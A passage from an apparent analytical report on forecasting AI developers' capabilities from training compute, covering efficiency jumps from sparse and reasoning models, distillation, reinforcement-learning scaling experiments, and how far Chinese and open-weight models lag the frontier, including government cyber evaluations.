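| Llama-3-70B | Llama-3.1-405B | × 4.8 | 129.5 | 129.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama 4 Maverick | × 0.3 | 122.6 | 133.1 | 11 |
| Qwen2-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | × 2.6 | 129.9 | 129.4 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-235B (April 2025) | × 0.6 | 127.3 | 139.7 | 17 |
| Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | Qwen3-Max | × 3.1 | 150.8 | 144.9 | 0.3 |

Both companies' offsets rose unevenly. Meta's hardly moved between Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and Alibaba's hardly moved between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5. In the next main generation, each company's efficiency rose by a factor of more than ten. An outsider watching either company in 2024, before that jump, could have concluded that its curve was stable.

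The flat stretch at Meta depends on the slope used. Llama 3 used almost ten times the compute of Llama 2, so with a slope of 7 the near-perfect forecast would miss by 3 points, equivalent to a factor of 2.4 in compute at that slope. The slope was also estimated from Llama models, though only by comparing models within each generation. But no plausible slope explains the jumps to Llama 4 and Qwen3, because those models used less compute than their predecessors and scored more than 5 and 10 points higher, respectively.

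Both jumps came with a change of design. Meta and Alibaba moved their flagships from dense to sparse models, and Alibaba also added reasoning. An outsider can see such a change in the weights or release notes on release day, and should then discard the old offset instead of averaging it with the new one. For a model that is still secret, the outsider could check whether other developers have recently made a change that the rival hasn't yet adopted. By April 2025, when Llama 4 and Qwen3 appeared, DeepSeek had been releasing large sparse models for nearly a year and had shown in January what reasoning added.

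Qwen3-Max probably doesn't reverse Alibaba's progress, although it appears about a quarter as efficient as the July model before it. Epoch AI grades the compute estimate for Qwen3-Max Speculative, and the version tested answers without long reasoning, whereas the July model was a reasoning version. Starting from the April version of Qwen3-235B instead gives a forecast of 144.7 for Qwen3-Max, almost exactly its actual score. An outsider who mixes reasoning and non-reasoning versions can find apparent drift in either direction.

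### OpenAI's reversal from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

OpenAI's models probably do not even rank in the same order by compute as by capability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, used 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that GPT-5, released six months later, used 6.6 × 10²⁵, nearly six times less. Yet GPT-5 has an ECI of 150, compared with 137.7 for GPT-4.5.

A line through GPT-4 (2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ECI 126.0) and GPT-4.5 has a slope of 9.3, close to the common slope, so it would not have looked suspicious. Someone who knew GPT-5's training compute in advance would have used this line to predict an ECI of 131, clearly below GPT-4.5. GPT-5 scored 19 points higher than that, a gap equivalent to roughly a 100-fold increase in compute.

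If we take Epoch AI's error ranges for compute literally and assume the errors are independent, the chance that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 is only about three in four. But the forecast misses even if GPT-5 used more. With compute at the top of GPT-5's range, 2.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the forecast would have been about 145, provided the figure for GPT-4.5 was right.

Reasoning again accounts for much of the miss. GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 were ordinary language models, while GPT-5 was trained to reason at length. Before GPT-5, OpenAI had released a reasoning model, o1, with an ECI of 142.8. A footnote in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether developers with little compute can compete, gives a speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1's compute. Predicting GPT-5's ECI from o1 gives 145, which is 5 points too low instead of 19. The remaining gap is a factor of about 3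 over eight months, which is in line with the higher end of the range for ordinary drift.

So the outsider would have needed to choose o1 as its calibration model and ignore GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 was newer and much larger. Making that choice in early 2025, without hindsight, would have required judging that OpenAI would put its effort into reasoning for its next flagship. Inspectors looking for undeclared runs would also have missed GPT-5 if they had searched only for runs larger than GPT-4.5.

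### Learning from other companies' models

Some of a developer's apparent efficiency may come from distilling its rivals' models. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. The accusation comes from a competitor, and it doesn't establish how much the copying helped. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained up to about 100 billion tokens of text, while about 4 billion are enough to distil R1 into another model.

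DeepSeek ran the best public experiment on the size of the effect in January 2025, when it trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. The table gives the results for three difficult tests.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
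| Qwen-32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen-14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen-7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen-1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

On MATH, a model distilled from R1, with a twenty-fifth of its active parameters, scored only 13 points lower. On GPQA, it scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI interprets these results to mean that distillation saved several orders of magnitude of pre-training compute on MATH but only several-fold on GPQA. A distilled model's offset therefore varies by skill. An outsider that calibrated on mathematics alone would greatly overestimate the compute factor for skills where distillation saves far less.

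The largest student saved the compute used for R1's reinforcement learning, but it didn't save any in pre-training. Alibaba used about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train Qwen2.5-32B, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3, on which R1 is built. Even with R1 as a teacher, the student scored 9 points lower than R1 on GPQA.

Evidence from broader tests is weaker. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most that sixfold saving. OpenAI probably also distils its small models from its large ones. The essay estimates from their speed that the small models may have several times fewer parameters than the large ones. People who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time.

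GPT-5 mini compares less well with GPT-5 on the ECI. It scores 145.6, which is 4.4 points lower and about what would be expected of an undistilled model with 2.8 times less compute. If GPT-5 mini used a third of GPT-5's compute, distillation added almost nothing on this measure, but if it used a tenth, distillation was equivalent to 3.6 times more compute. OpenAI hasn't published either model's size, so the comparison can't show how much distillation helped.

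From this evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad range of skills several-fold, but probably not tenfold. A factor of 3 to 5 corresponds to 5 to 7 points on the ECI. That is a large difference when fitting a curve, about as much as reasoning added to V3. Because the saving is probably less than tenfold, distillation from other companies is unlikely to explain the whole factor of 21 between V3 and V3.2, even if Anthropic's accusation against DeepSeek is right.

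### Whether a copied advantage survives in a larger run

A developer can gain an offset from distillation only if it has a better model to copy. Suppose the best public model a rival can copy has an ECI of 158. The rival's own methods give an ECI of 140 at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and copying adds 7 points, so its released model scores 147.

If the rival trains with ten times the compute, the outsider's forecast is 157. That is below the best public model, so the rival may well keep most of its advantage. With a hundred times the compute, the forecast is 167, but the rival's own methods give 160 and the public teacher can add little more. The forecast could be up to 7 points too high, which is equivalent to overestimating the run's compute fivefold.

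The advantage might not vanish completely. A rival can use copied data to give a model basic reasoning skills with little compute, then improve it with its own reinforcement learning until it surpasses the model that produced the data. But Epoch AI argues that a company needs large-scale reinforcement learning of its own to get a model to reason well across many kinds of task, so copying can't replace it. If copying saves only a fixed amount of early training, that amount becomes a smaller share of the total as training runs grow.

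Companies can also distil from models they trained themselves. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate expert models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to imitate them all. No outsider can cut off access to these expert models, and the gain from distillation can carry over to a training run beyond the public frontier. However, the 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP figure for V4 Pro excludes the compute used for the experts.

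The outsider can't tell from a score alone whether the teacher models were the rival's own or another developer's. Uneven results may be a hint, since distilled models tend to do better on popular benchmarks than on broad knowledge. V4 Pro shows a similar gap between mathematics and private software-engineering problems, but heavy training on mathematics would produce the same gap. Evidence about the rival's access to other developers' models is more direct. If the leading companies block the rival's accounts or keep their strongest models from the public, the outsider should expect copying to contribute less to the rival's next generation.

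Leaving a copied offset in the forecast is usually the cautious choice for inspectors estimating an undeclared training run, because it raises the estimate of the hidden model's capability.

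## Experiments on reinforcement-learning compute

A curve fitted to pre-training compute alone leaves out the capability that reinforcement learning (RL) adds, as seen in DeepSeek's successive models built on V3. Adding RL compute to the total is not an easy fix, because an RL operation doesn't add the same capability as a pre-training operation and is harder for outsiders to count.

### How reinforcement learning uses compute

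RL repeats a short cycle. The model writes several attempts at each problem in a batch. A checker scores the attempts, for example by comparing the final answer with the known one or running code against tests. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts that scored above the average for their problem more likely, and the others less likely.

In the standard set-up of Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, one cycle covers 48 mathematics problems with 16 attempts at each, and an attempt can run to about 14,000 tokens. Generating a token takes a forward pass, about 2 operations per parameter. The update takes a forward and a backward pass over the same token, which adds 6. So

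RL compute ≈ 8 × parameters × tokens generated

compared with 6 operations per parameter for each pre-training token. For a model with 8 billion parameters and attempts averaging 10,000 tokens, a cycle of 768 attempts takes about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The multiplier of 8 is only a typical value. If all 16 attempts at a problem succeed, or all fail, the model learns nothing from comparing them. Khatri and colleagues drop such problems from the update, so those tokens take only 2 operations per parameter. If the checker is a language model, it adds operations too, about 2 per parameter for each token it reads if it is as large as the trained model. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026), which compares ways of dividing a fixed RL budget, counts this checking as part of the budget, but a developer's published figure may not. RL attempts are also often longer than pre-training texts,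 so the attention operations that the parameter rule leaves out matter more.

Chips also work less efficiently during RL than during pre-training, when they process thousands of tokens at once. In generation, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for every new token and spends much of its time waiting. Generating many attempts in parallel reduces the waste but doesn't remove it.

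In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, 64 of 80 chips generated attempts and the other 16 updated the model. If the updates used every attempt, the 64 generating chips performed only a quarter of the operations, and each did a twelfth as much work per hour as a training chip. If the training chips reached 40% of their peak speed, the generating chips reached about 3%, and the average for all 80 was about 11%. An outsider who assumed the usual 30–50% of peak speed for those chip-hours would overestimate the RL compute three- to fivefold.

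### An S-shaped curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to find out how performance grows with RL compute. They trained mostly an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and tested it every 100 updates on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of the training data. The share of attempts that succeeded followed

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

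where *C* is RL compute in chip-hours, *R₀* is the starting score and *A* is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited compute. *C_mid* is the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the score rises around that point. The table gives the fitted values for four runs.

| Run | Ceiling *A* | Midpoint *C_mid* (chip-hours) | Steepness *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
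| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Batch of 2,048 instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout, 17 billion active parameters) | 71.0% | 4,242 | 1.65 |

With the standard recipe, the model achieves half its possible gain after 2,542 chip-hours, 93% after 10,000 and 98% after 20,000. The run with longer attempts achieves 44% of its possible gain after 10,000 chip-hours but has a higher performance ceiling. A recipe that performs worse than another at low compute can therefore perform better than it at high compute.

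The returns to RL compute depend heavily on where a model lies on this curve. Suppose the standard model started at 30%, a value invented for this example. Raising RL compute from *C_mid* to ten times *C_mid* would increase its score by 0.61 in log-odds, not far below the gain from ten times more pre-training compute at the common slope of about 0.8. The next tenfold increase in RL compute would add only 0.02.

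### How far early results predicted later ones

The largest run took 100,000 chip-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000, and the measured scores for the rest closely followed its predictions. They did the same for Scout, using the first 16,000 chip-hours to predict its progress up to 45,000, and for many runs of 16,000 chip-hours, using the first 8,000. Three repeats of one run gave ceilings within 1.5 percentage points of each other.

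These tests are easier than they look because the curves were already flattening. By the fitted values, the largest run had achieved 93% of its possible gain at 50,000 chip-hours and 98% at 100,000, so the second half of the run added at most 3 percentage points. The choice of curve still mattered, since a power law like those used for pre-training loss put the ceiling at 100% when fitted to the same first half.

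An outsider sees only the finished model, which is a single point on the curve, and can't tell from it whether performance is near its ceiling. Even Khatri and colleagues' forecasts extended only to two or three times the compute used in the fit, while an outsider may want to predict the effect of a tenfold increase.

### What moved the ceiling

Outsiders could not see some of the choices that raised the ceiling. Small numerical differences between the software that generates attempts and the software that updates the model can destabilize training. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers to reduce these differences, the fitted ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. That is an increase of 0.37 in log-odds, the same gain that 2.9 times as much pre-training compute would give with a slope of 0.8. Replacing the loss function, the formula that turns scores into parameter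 changes, also raised the ceiling a lot.

Other choices, such as how to average the loss over attempts or normalise the scores, mostly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. After Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe, undoing any single one moved the ceiling by no more than about 2 points. If mature recipes are this robust, RL efficiency may differ less between leading developers than the early experiments suggest. But longer attempts, larger batches and a larger model still raised the finished recipe's ceiling.

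RL runs can also fail. Khatri and colleagues' version of DeepSeek's published recipe became unstable after about 6,000 chip-hours, as more and more of the model's attempts ran past the length limit. Two developers can therefore spend the same RL compute and get very different gains, because one may have wasted much of it on a failed run.

### Newer experiments

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler rule in which each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points. The team trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on mathematics in one run and on mathematics with some coding problems in another. Both rules fitted the first 200 updates almost perfectly. When the team continued training to 350 updates, nearly twice the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the simpler rule, while the mixed run flattened as the S-curve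 predicted. Even a developer with a full record of the first 200 updates therefore could not have told which rule would hold.

Their forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for average scores, but less so for coding and planning tests. They point out that earlier forecasts, including those by Khatri and colleagues and those in Tan, Geng and colleagues' *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), were checked only on problems like those in training. An outsider doesn't know which problems a rival trained on, so its tests are closer to the harder case, where test problems differ from training problems. The same mathematics training even moved the scores of Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics.

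How a developer divides its RL compute matters as well. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H200 to vary three quantities whose product is the total number of attempts:

attempts = problems per update × attempts per problem × updates

The best number of attempts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. In one set of experiments, 512 attempts remained the best choice even when 2,048 were possible. The researchers' explanation is that a fixed base model can learn only a limited amount from a fixed set of problems. A rival that runs short of suitable problems would therefore get little from further RL compute, and an outsider could not easily detect the shortage.

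The study closest to an outsider's problem varies pre-training and RL together. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, did this with chess, because small models can learn it and a program can check every move. They pre-trained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then trained a selection of them with RL on chess puzzles, covering 36 combinations of pre-training and RL, and arrived at the rule

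score = f(pre-training loss) + g × (log₁₀ RL compute − log₁₀ reference compute)

Here *f* is a curve that gives the score at a reference amount of RL compute, and *g* is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Models with a lower pre-training loss scored higher after RL, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at the smallest amount of RL compute and 0.99 at the largest. *g* also rose with the amount of pre-training data. Better pre-training thus gave RL a better start and made each additional unit of RL compute more productive.

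Shen and colleagues used the rule to calculate the best share of a fixed compute budget to give to RL. That share rose with the budget, from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. The rule also predicted runs left out of the fit, provided that the pre-training loss was known. For a hidden model, an outsider would have to estimate that loss from the model's size and data.

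Chess puzzles differ greatly from the tasks that governments worry about, and the largest of these models is tiny by current standards. However, Shen and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated part of the study with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. With more pre-training, the model scored higher after RL and improved faster during it. The direction of the effect is therefore more likely to carry over than the exact shares.

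Experiments outside language models suggest that the choice of measure matters too. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained programs to play two computer games. The average game score didn't extrapolate well. They then rated the programs with Elo, the chess rating system, by comparing which program did better in each of many copies of a game. The rating rose by 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute in one game and 224 in the other, and forecasts held for compute increases of up to a hundredfold. This is another reason to prefer a capability index to raw scores. However, Zheng and colleagues don't expect a scaling law to exist for every environment. In one of the games, the best model size fell for a while as compute increased.

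### What developers have disclosed

Most public information on the RL shares of real models is about open-weight ones. Much of it comes from Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, written when reasoning models were less than a year old. The chip-hours for R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by RL alone, are DeepSeek's figure as cited by Khatri and colleagues. The last row is Epoch AI's total for V3.2 minus V3's pre-training, so it includes all later training, whether or not it was RL.

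| Model | Basis | RL compute (FLOP) | Relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | About 460 million generated tokens | 4 × 10¹⁹ | Under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 140,000 H100-hours | About 10²³ | Under 1% |
| R1-Zero (DeepSeek) | 100,000 H800-hours at 10–30% utilisation | 0.4–1.1 × 10²³ | 1–3% |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | About 2 trillion generated tokens | 6 × 10²³ | About 20% |
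| V3.2 (DeepSeek) | Total minus pre-training | 9 × 10²³ | About 27% |

The rows for R1-Zero and R1 are hard to reconcile. Khatri and colleagues give R1-Zero's RL as 3.75% of pre-training, measured in chip-hours. The share of operations should be smaller, because utilisation is probably lower in RL. Even at the full 16-bit speed of the H800, 100,000 chip-hours allow only 3.6 × 10²³ operations, so the estimate of 6 × 10²³ for R1 can't describe R1-Zero's run. R1's further training could account for some of the difference. But Epoch AI's newer table of models implies only about 2 × 10²³ operations for all of R1's later training, so the estimate of 20% is probably too high.

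A model may still have gained a lot from RL when RL took only a small share of its compute, because its developer can copy some of the benefit of RL that another company paid for. Before RL, Nvidia trained its model on reasoning text written by R1, and Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on text from OpenAI's o3-mini.

For the closed models, companies have published ratios instead of amounts. OpenAI said that it trained o3 with ten times the compute of o1, which it had released four months earlier. Epoch AI takes this to mean RL compute. On OpenAI's chart, an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute scored about 25% on a mathematics competition, which would be unlikely if the chart showed total compute. According to Khatri and colleagues, xAI increased RL compute by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Neither ratio shows how large RL compute was relative to pre-training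 compute, because a tenfold increase could take it from 0.1% of pre-training compute to 1%, or from 10% to 100%.

In April 2026 Meta published curves showing that its Muse Spark model improved smoothly with more RL, both on its training problems and on held-out tasks. Meta measured RL compute in steps. To convert steps to operations, an outsider would need the number and length of the attempts in each step and the model's size.

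### The argument over returns

Epoch AI and the philosopher Toby Ord agree that the early growth in RL compute could not last. If RL takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, a developer can multiply it by 100 and only double the total. Multiplying it by 100 again makes the total about 50 times larger. In its essay, Epoch AI expected RL compute to catch up with the largest training runs within about a year if it kept growing tenfold every few months. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was then growing about fourfold a year.

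Epoch AI noted that the RL scaling curves OpenAI and DeepSeek had published looked much like those for pre-training, at least in mathematics and coding, with performance rising by a similar amount each time compute was multiplied by the same factor. It therefore expected the next few increases in RL compute to bring large gains. It was less sure that developers could find enough good problems, or that the gains would spread to subjects where answers are harder to check.

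In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's data to compare RL compute with inference compute, which a model uses when it answers a question. He found that RL compute typically had to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute. A tenfold increase in RL compute therefore gave half the gain of a tenfold increase in inference compute. He argues that RL brought impressive gains only because it started from so little compute, and that most future gains will require models to write much longer chains of reasoning.

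Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, calls his framing useful but points out that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. It also calls the data on RL scaling thin. The first objection concerns his economic conclusion and does not affect the ratio of 10,000 to 100. The second matters more to an outsider, because a ratio read from a few charts of one company's models may not hold for another company.

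The S-curve could reconcile the two views. A developer on the steep part of the curve would see the gains that Epoch AI expected, and near the ceiling it would see even worse returns than Ord described. Frontier developers can raise the ceiling as they approach it, though, by changing the model or the set of problems.

Introducing RL is also different from increasing the compute spent on it. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's advantage over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, to a major innovation in method, since OpenAI did not use much more training compute. An outsider should therefore treat the gain from a rival's first reasoning model as a change in the offset of the rival's curve. Only later increases in RL compute provide much evidence about its returns.

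### A curve with two inputs

A curve with a single compute figure can't represent a change like the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, in which capability rose while total compute probably fell. The simplest extension gives each kind of compute its own slope:

logit = a + b × log₁₀ P + g × log₁₀ R

Here *P* is pre-training compute, *R* is RL compute, and *b* and *g* are the gains from a tenfold increase in *P* and *R* respectively. The formula applies only to models that have had some RL, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

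Suppose that a rival has two runs of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It divides the first 10 to 1 between pre-training and RL, and the second 6 to 5, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP. The difference between their expected logits is

b × log₁₀(6 / 10) + g × log₁₀(5 / 1) = −0.22 b + 0.70 g

The next table uses a *b* of 0.8, close to the common slope. The values of *g* are illustrative, since no study has measured *g* for frontier models on this scale. The last column shows the second model's expected score if the first model scores 50%.

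| Gain from tenfold RL compute (*g*) | Second model minus first (logits) | Second model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.18 | 46% |
| 0.3 | +0.03 | 51% |
| 1 | +0.52 | 63% |

An outsider who knows only the total would predict the same score for both. If *g* is about 0.3, this hardly matters. If it is 1, the second run performs as well as the first would with 4.5 times the pre-training compute and the same RL compute.

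More calibration models don't necessarily help. If the rival always spends a tenth as much on RL as on pre-training, log₁₀ *R* equals log₁₀ *P* − 1, and the curve becomes

logit = (a − g) + (b + g) × log₁₀ P

The released models then show only the sum of the two slopes. With *b* at 0.8 and *g* at 0.3, the models lie on a line with a slope of 1.1, and a curve based on total compute alone fits them perfectly. Suppose the rival's next run uses ten times the total compute but almost the same amount of pre-training. The old line predicts a rise of 1.1 in log-odds, from 50% to 75%, but RL compute is about 100 times higher, so the actual rise is 0.6, to 65%.

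To separate the slopes, the outsider needs models whose RL compute varies while their pre-training stays the same. DeepSeek's R1, its May update and V3.2 all share V3's pre-training, but even these three, which are among the best-documented reasoning models, are not enough to estimate *g*. Epoch AI's totals put their later training at about 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and their ECI scores are 139.9, 142.2 and 146.5. The change from R1 to the May update implies a gain of 4 index points for each tenfold increase in later training, and the change from the update to V3.2 implies 39. The second figure is far too high because DeepSeek also improved its methods, and because small errors in the totals become large errors in the differences between them.

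A rival that divides its compute well may be easier to predict, because if it always chose the best split, its total compute would be enough to predict the result. In the two-input curve, the best share for RL is *g* / (*b* + *g*), which is 27% when *b* is 0.8 and *g* is 0.3. With *b* still at 0.8, the chess study's best shares of 20–28% would correspond to values of *g* between 0.2 and 0.3, but this is only a hint because the study used raw scores and very small models. The best share in that study also rose with the budget, which the two-input curve can't reproduce unless *g* increases with pre-training.

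Inspectors who know only the total can assume the best split, so that they don't underestimate the hidden model by getting the split wrong. For a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with *g* at 0.3, the best split would add only 0.07 in log-odds to the 10-to-1 run, but 0.32 to a run with an RL share of 1%. The assumption therefore matters most for a rival whose public models have had very little RL.

If inspectors estimate compute from chips, not knowing the split between pre-training and RL also distorts their estimate of the total. If pre-training reaches 35% utilisation and RL 11%, the 6-to-5 run would take about 1.7 times as many chip-hours as the 10-to-1 run, although both perform the same number of operations. An outsider who assumed 35% throughout would estimate 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the 10-to-1 run and 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the 6-to-5 run.

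### Reasoning effort at test time

A reasoning model's score also depends on how long it may think. Many developers let users choose an effort level or set a limit on tokens, so one model can produce several scores with no change in training compute. A further term can represent this:

logit = a + b × log₁₀ P + g × log₁₀ R + t × log₁₀ E

where *E* is the average number of tokens the model writes per question, and *t* is the gain from a tenfold increase in it. On Ord's ratio, *t* is twice *g*. If *g* is 0.3, then *t* is 0.6, and doubling the length of the reasoning adds 0.18 in log-odds, as much as four times the RL compute.

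Test-time effort can distort an estimate of *g*, because models often reason for longer after more RL. Suppose a rival increases RL compute tenfold, and its new model writes 20,000 tokens per question, up from 5,000. With the same illustrative slopes, the score rises by 0.30 from RL and 0.36 from the longer reasoning. An outsider who attributed the whole rise to RL compute would estimate *g* at 0.66, more than twice its true value.

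Even the extended formula is too simple if Ord is right that RL mostly teaches models to make good use of longer reasoning. A model might then show almost none of the gain from additional RL under a tight token limit and all of it under a generous one. The outsider should test each calibration model at several token limits and fit a separate curve for each limit. The outsider can often get the token counts from its bill, even when the developer hides the reasoning.

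Repeated attempts are another form of effort, and they reduce the apparent benefit of RL. In the experiments of Shen and colleagues, RL greatly increased the share of puzzles that models solved at the first attempt, but for the larger models it hardly changed the share solved at least once in 16 attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues often found that RL improved a model's results on a single attempt but reduced the number of mathematics problems it solved within 1,024 attempts. One exception was a planning task that the base model rarely solved, where RL raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

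A rival that can check answers automatically could get some of the benefit of RL by letting a less-trained model try many times. For tasks whose answers can be checked this way, the outsider should compare calibration models over many attempts and base its forecast on the number of attempts and tokens the rival could use, which may far exceed what it offers the public.

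## How far released models lag behind the best ones

The release lag is how far a rival's public models trail its own best unreleased ones. But governments and research groups mostly measure how far a country's or company's public models trail the best public models in the world. If a Chinese developer's public model trails the American leaders by six months, the developer might have an unreleased model that matches theirs, or it might have nothing better. The published comparisons would look the same in either case.

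A rival's lag behind the best models shows whether the rival has stronger public models to learn from, and so how fast its compute-to-capability curve is likely to change.

### Lags behind the public frontier

Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. They also scored 8 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

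These two figures don't agree well. At the recent rate of 14 to 15 points a year, 8 points is between six and seven months of progress. Epoch AI's lag estimate is shorter because its test is lenient. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the benchmark data, so noisy scores make the lag look shorter. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag was six months.

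Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months and peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. This comparison treats two models as equal if they are within one ECI point of each other.

The lag falls when a new Chinese model comes out and then grows by a day every day until the next one. By the same rule and Epoch AI's newer scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was 5.7 months behind when it came out in January 2026. By the end of March, when Alibaba released a better model, the lag had grown to 7.7 months. A single figure for the lag can therefore be off by a couple of months depending on the day it is measured.

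### Government tests of Chinese models

The American government's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the best models, but the size of the lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI got the longer lag from its own set of benchmarks, some of them not public, which it had committed to before seeing any results.

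On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro, released the same month, scored 800. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so if V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a given task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier, on overall capability and Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, on cyber tasks. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software-engineering test that Z.ai could not have trained on.

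The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result on cyber skills in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks that models must attack from start to finish. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

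AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because the test used few networks. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated their capabilities slightly.

The lag in months can shrink even as the gap in capability grows. In April 2026, AISI observed some of its largest jumps in cyber ability, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Such a jump widens the capability gap at once, but the lag in months grows only as time passes without anyone catching up. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on AISI's short tasks, yet in CAISI's testing it scored 21% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while Mythos Preview scored 57%.

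Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, shows the same gap. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 did not run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best American models did so in an average of 20. The agencies based K3's overall cyber score on ExploitBench alone, so the score's uncertainty interval is wide.

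Yet by another measure, K3 had no lag. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models, on the text ranking of Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

### The latest estimates

Later reports disagree in the same way. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, October 2026) described a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put the best Chinese model only 3% behind on LiveBench, a general test of language models, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Near the top of a test, a small gap in scores can mean a long or short lag, depending on how fast the leaders are still improving on it.

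Tools can also close the gap. Without them, V4.1 Flash scored 36.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 56.3%, according to the OhmyNews article *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. With web search and code execution, V4.1 Flash scored 63.9% and Claude Opus 5 scored 63.6%.

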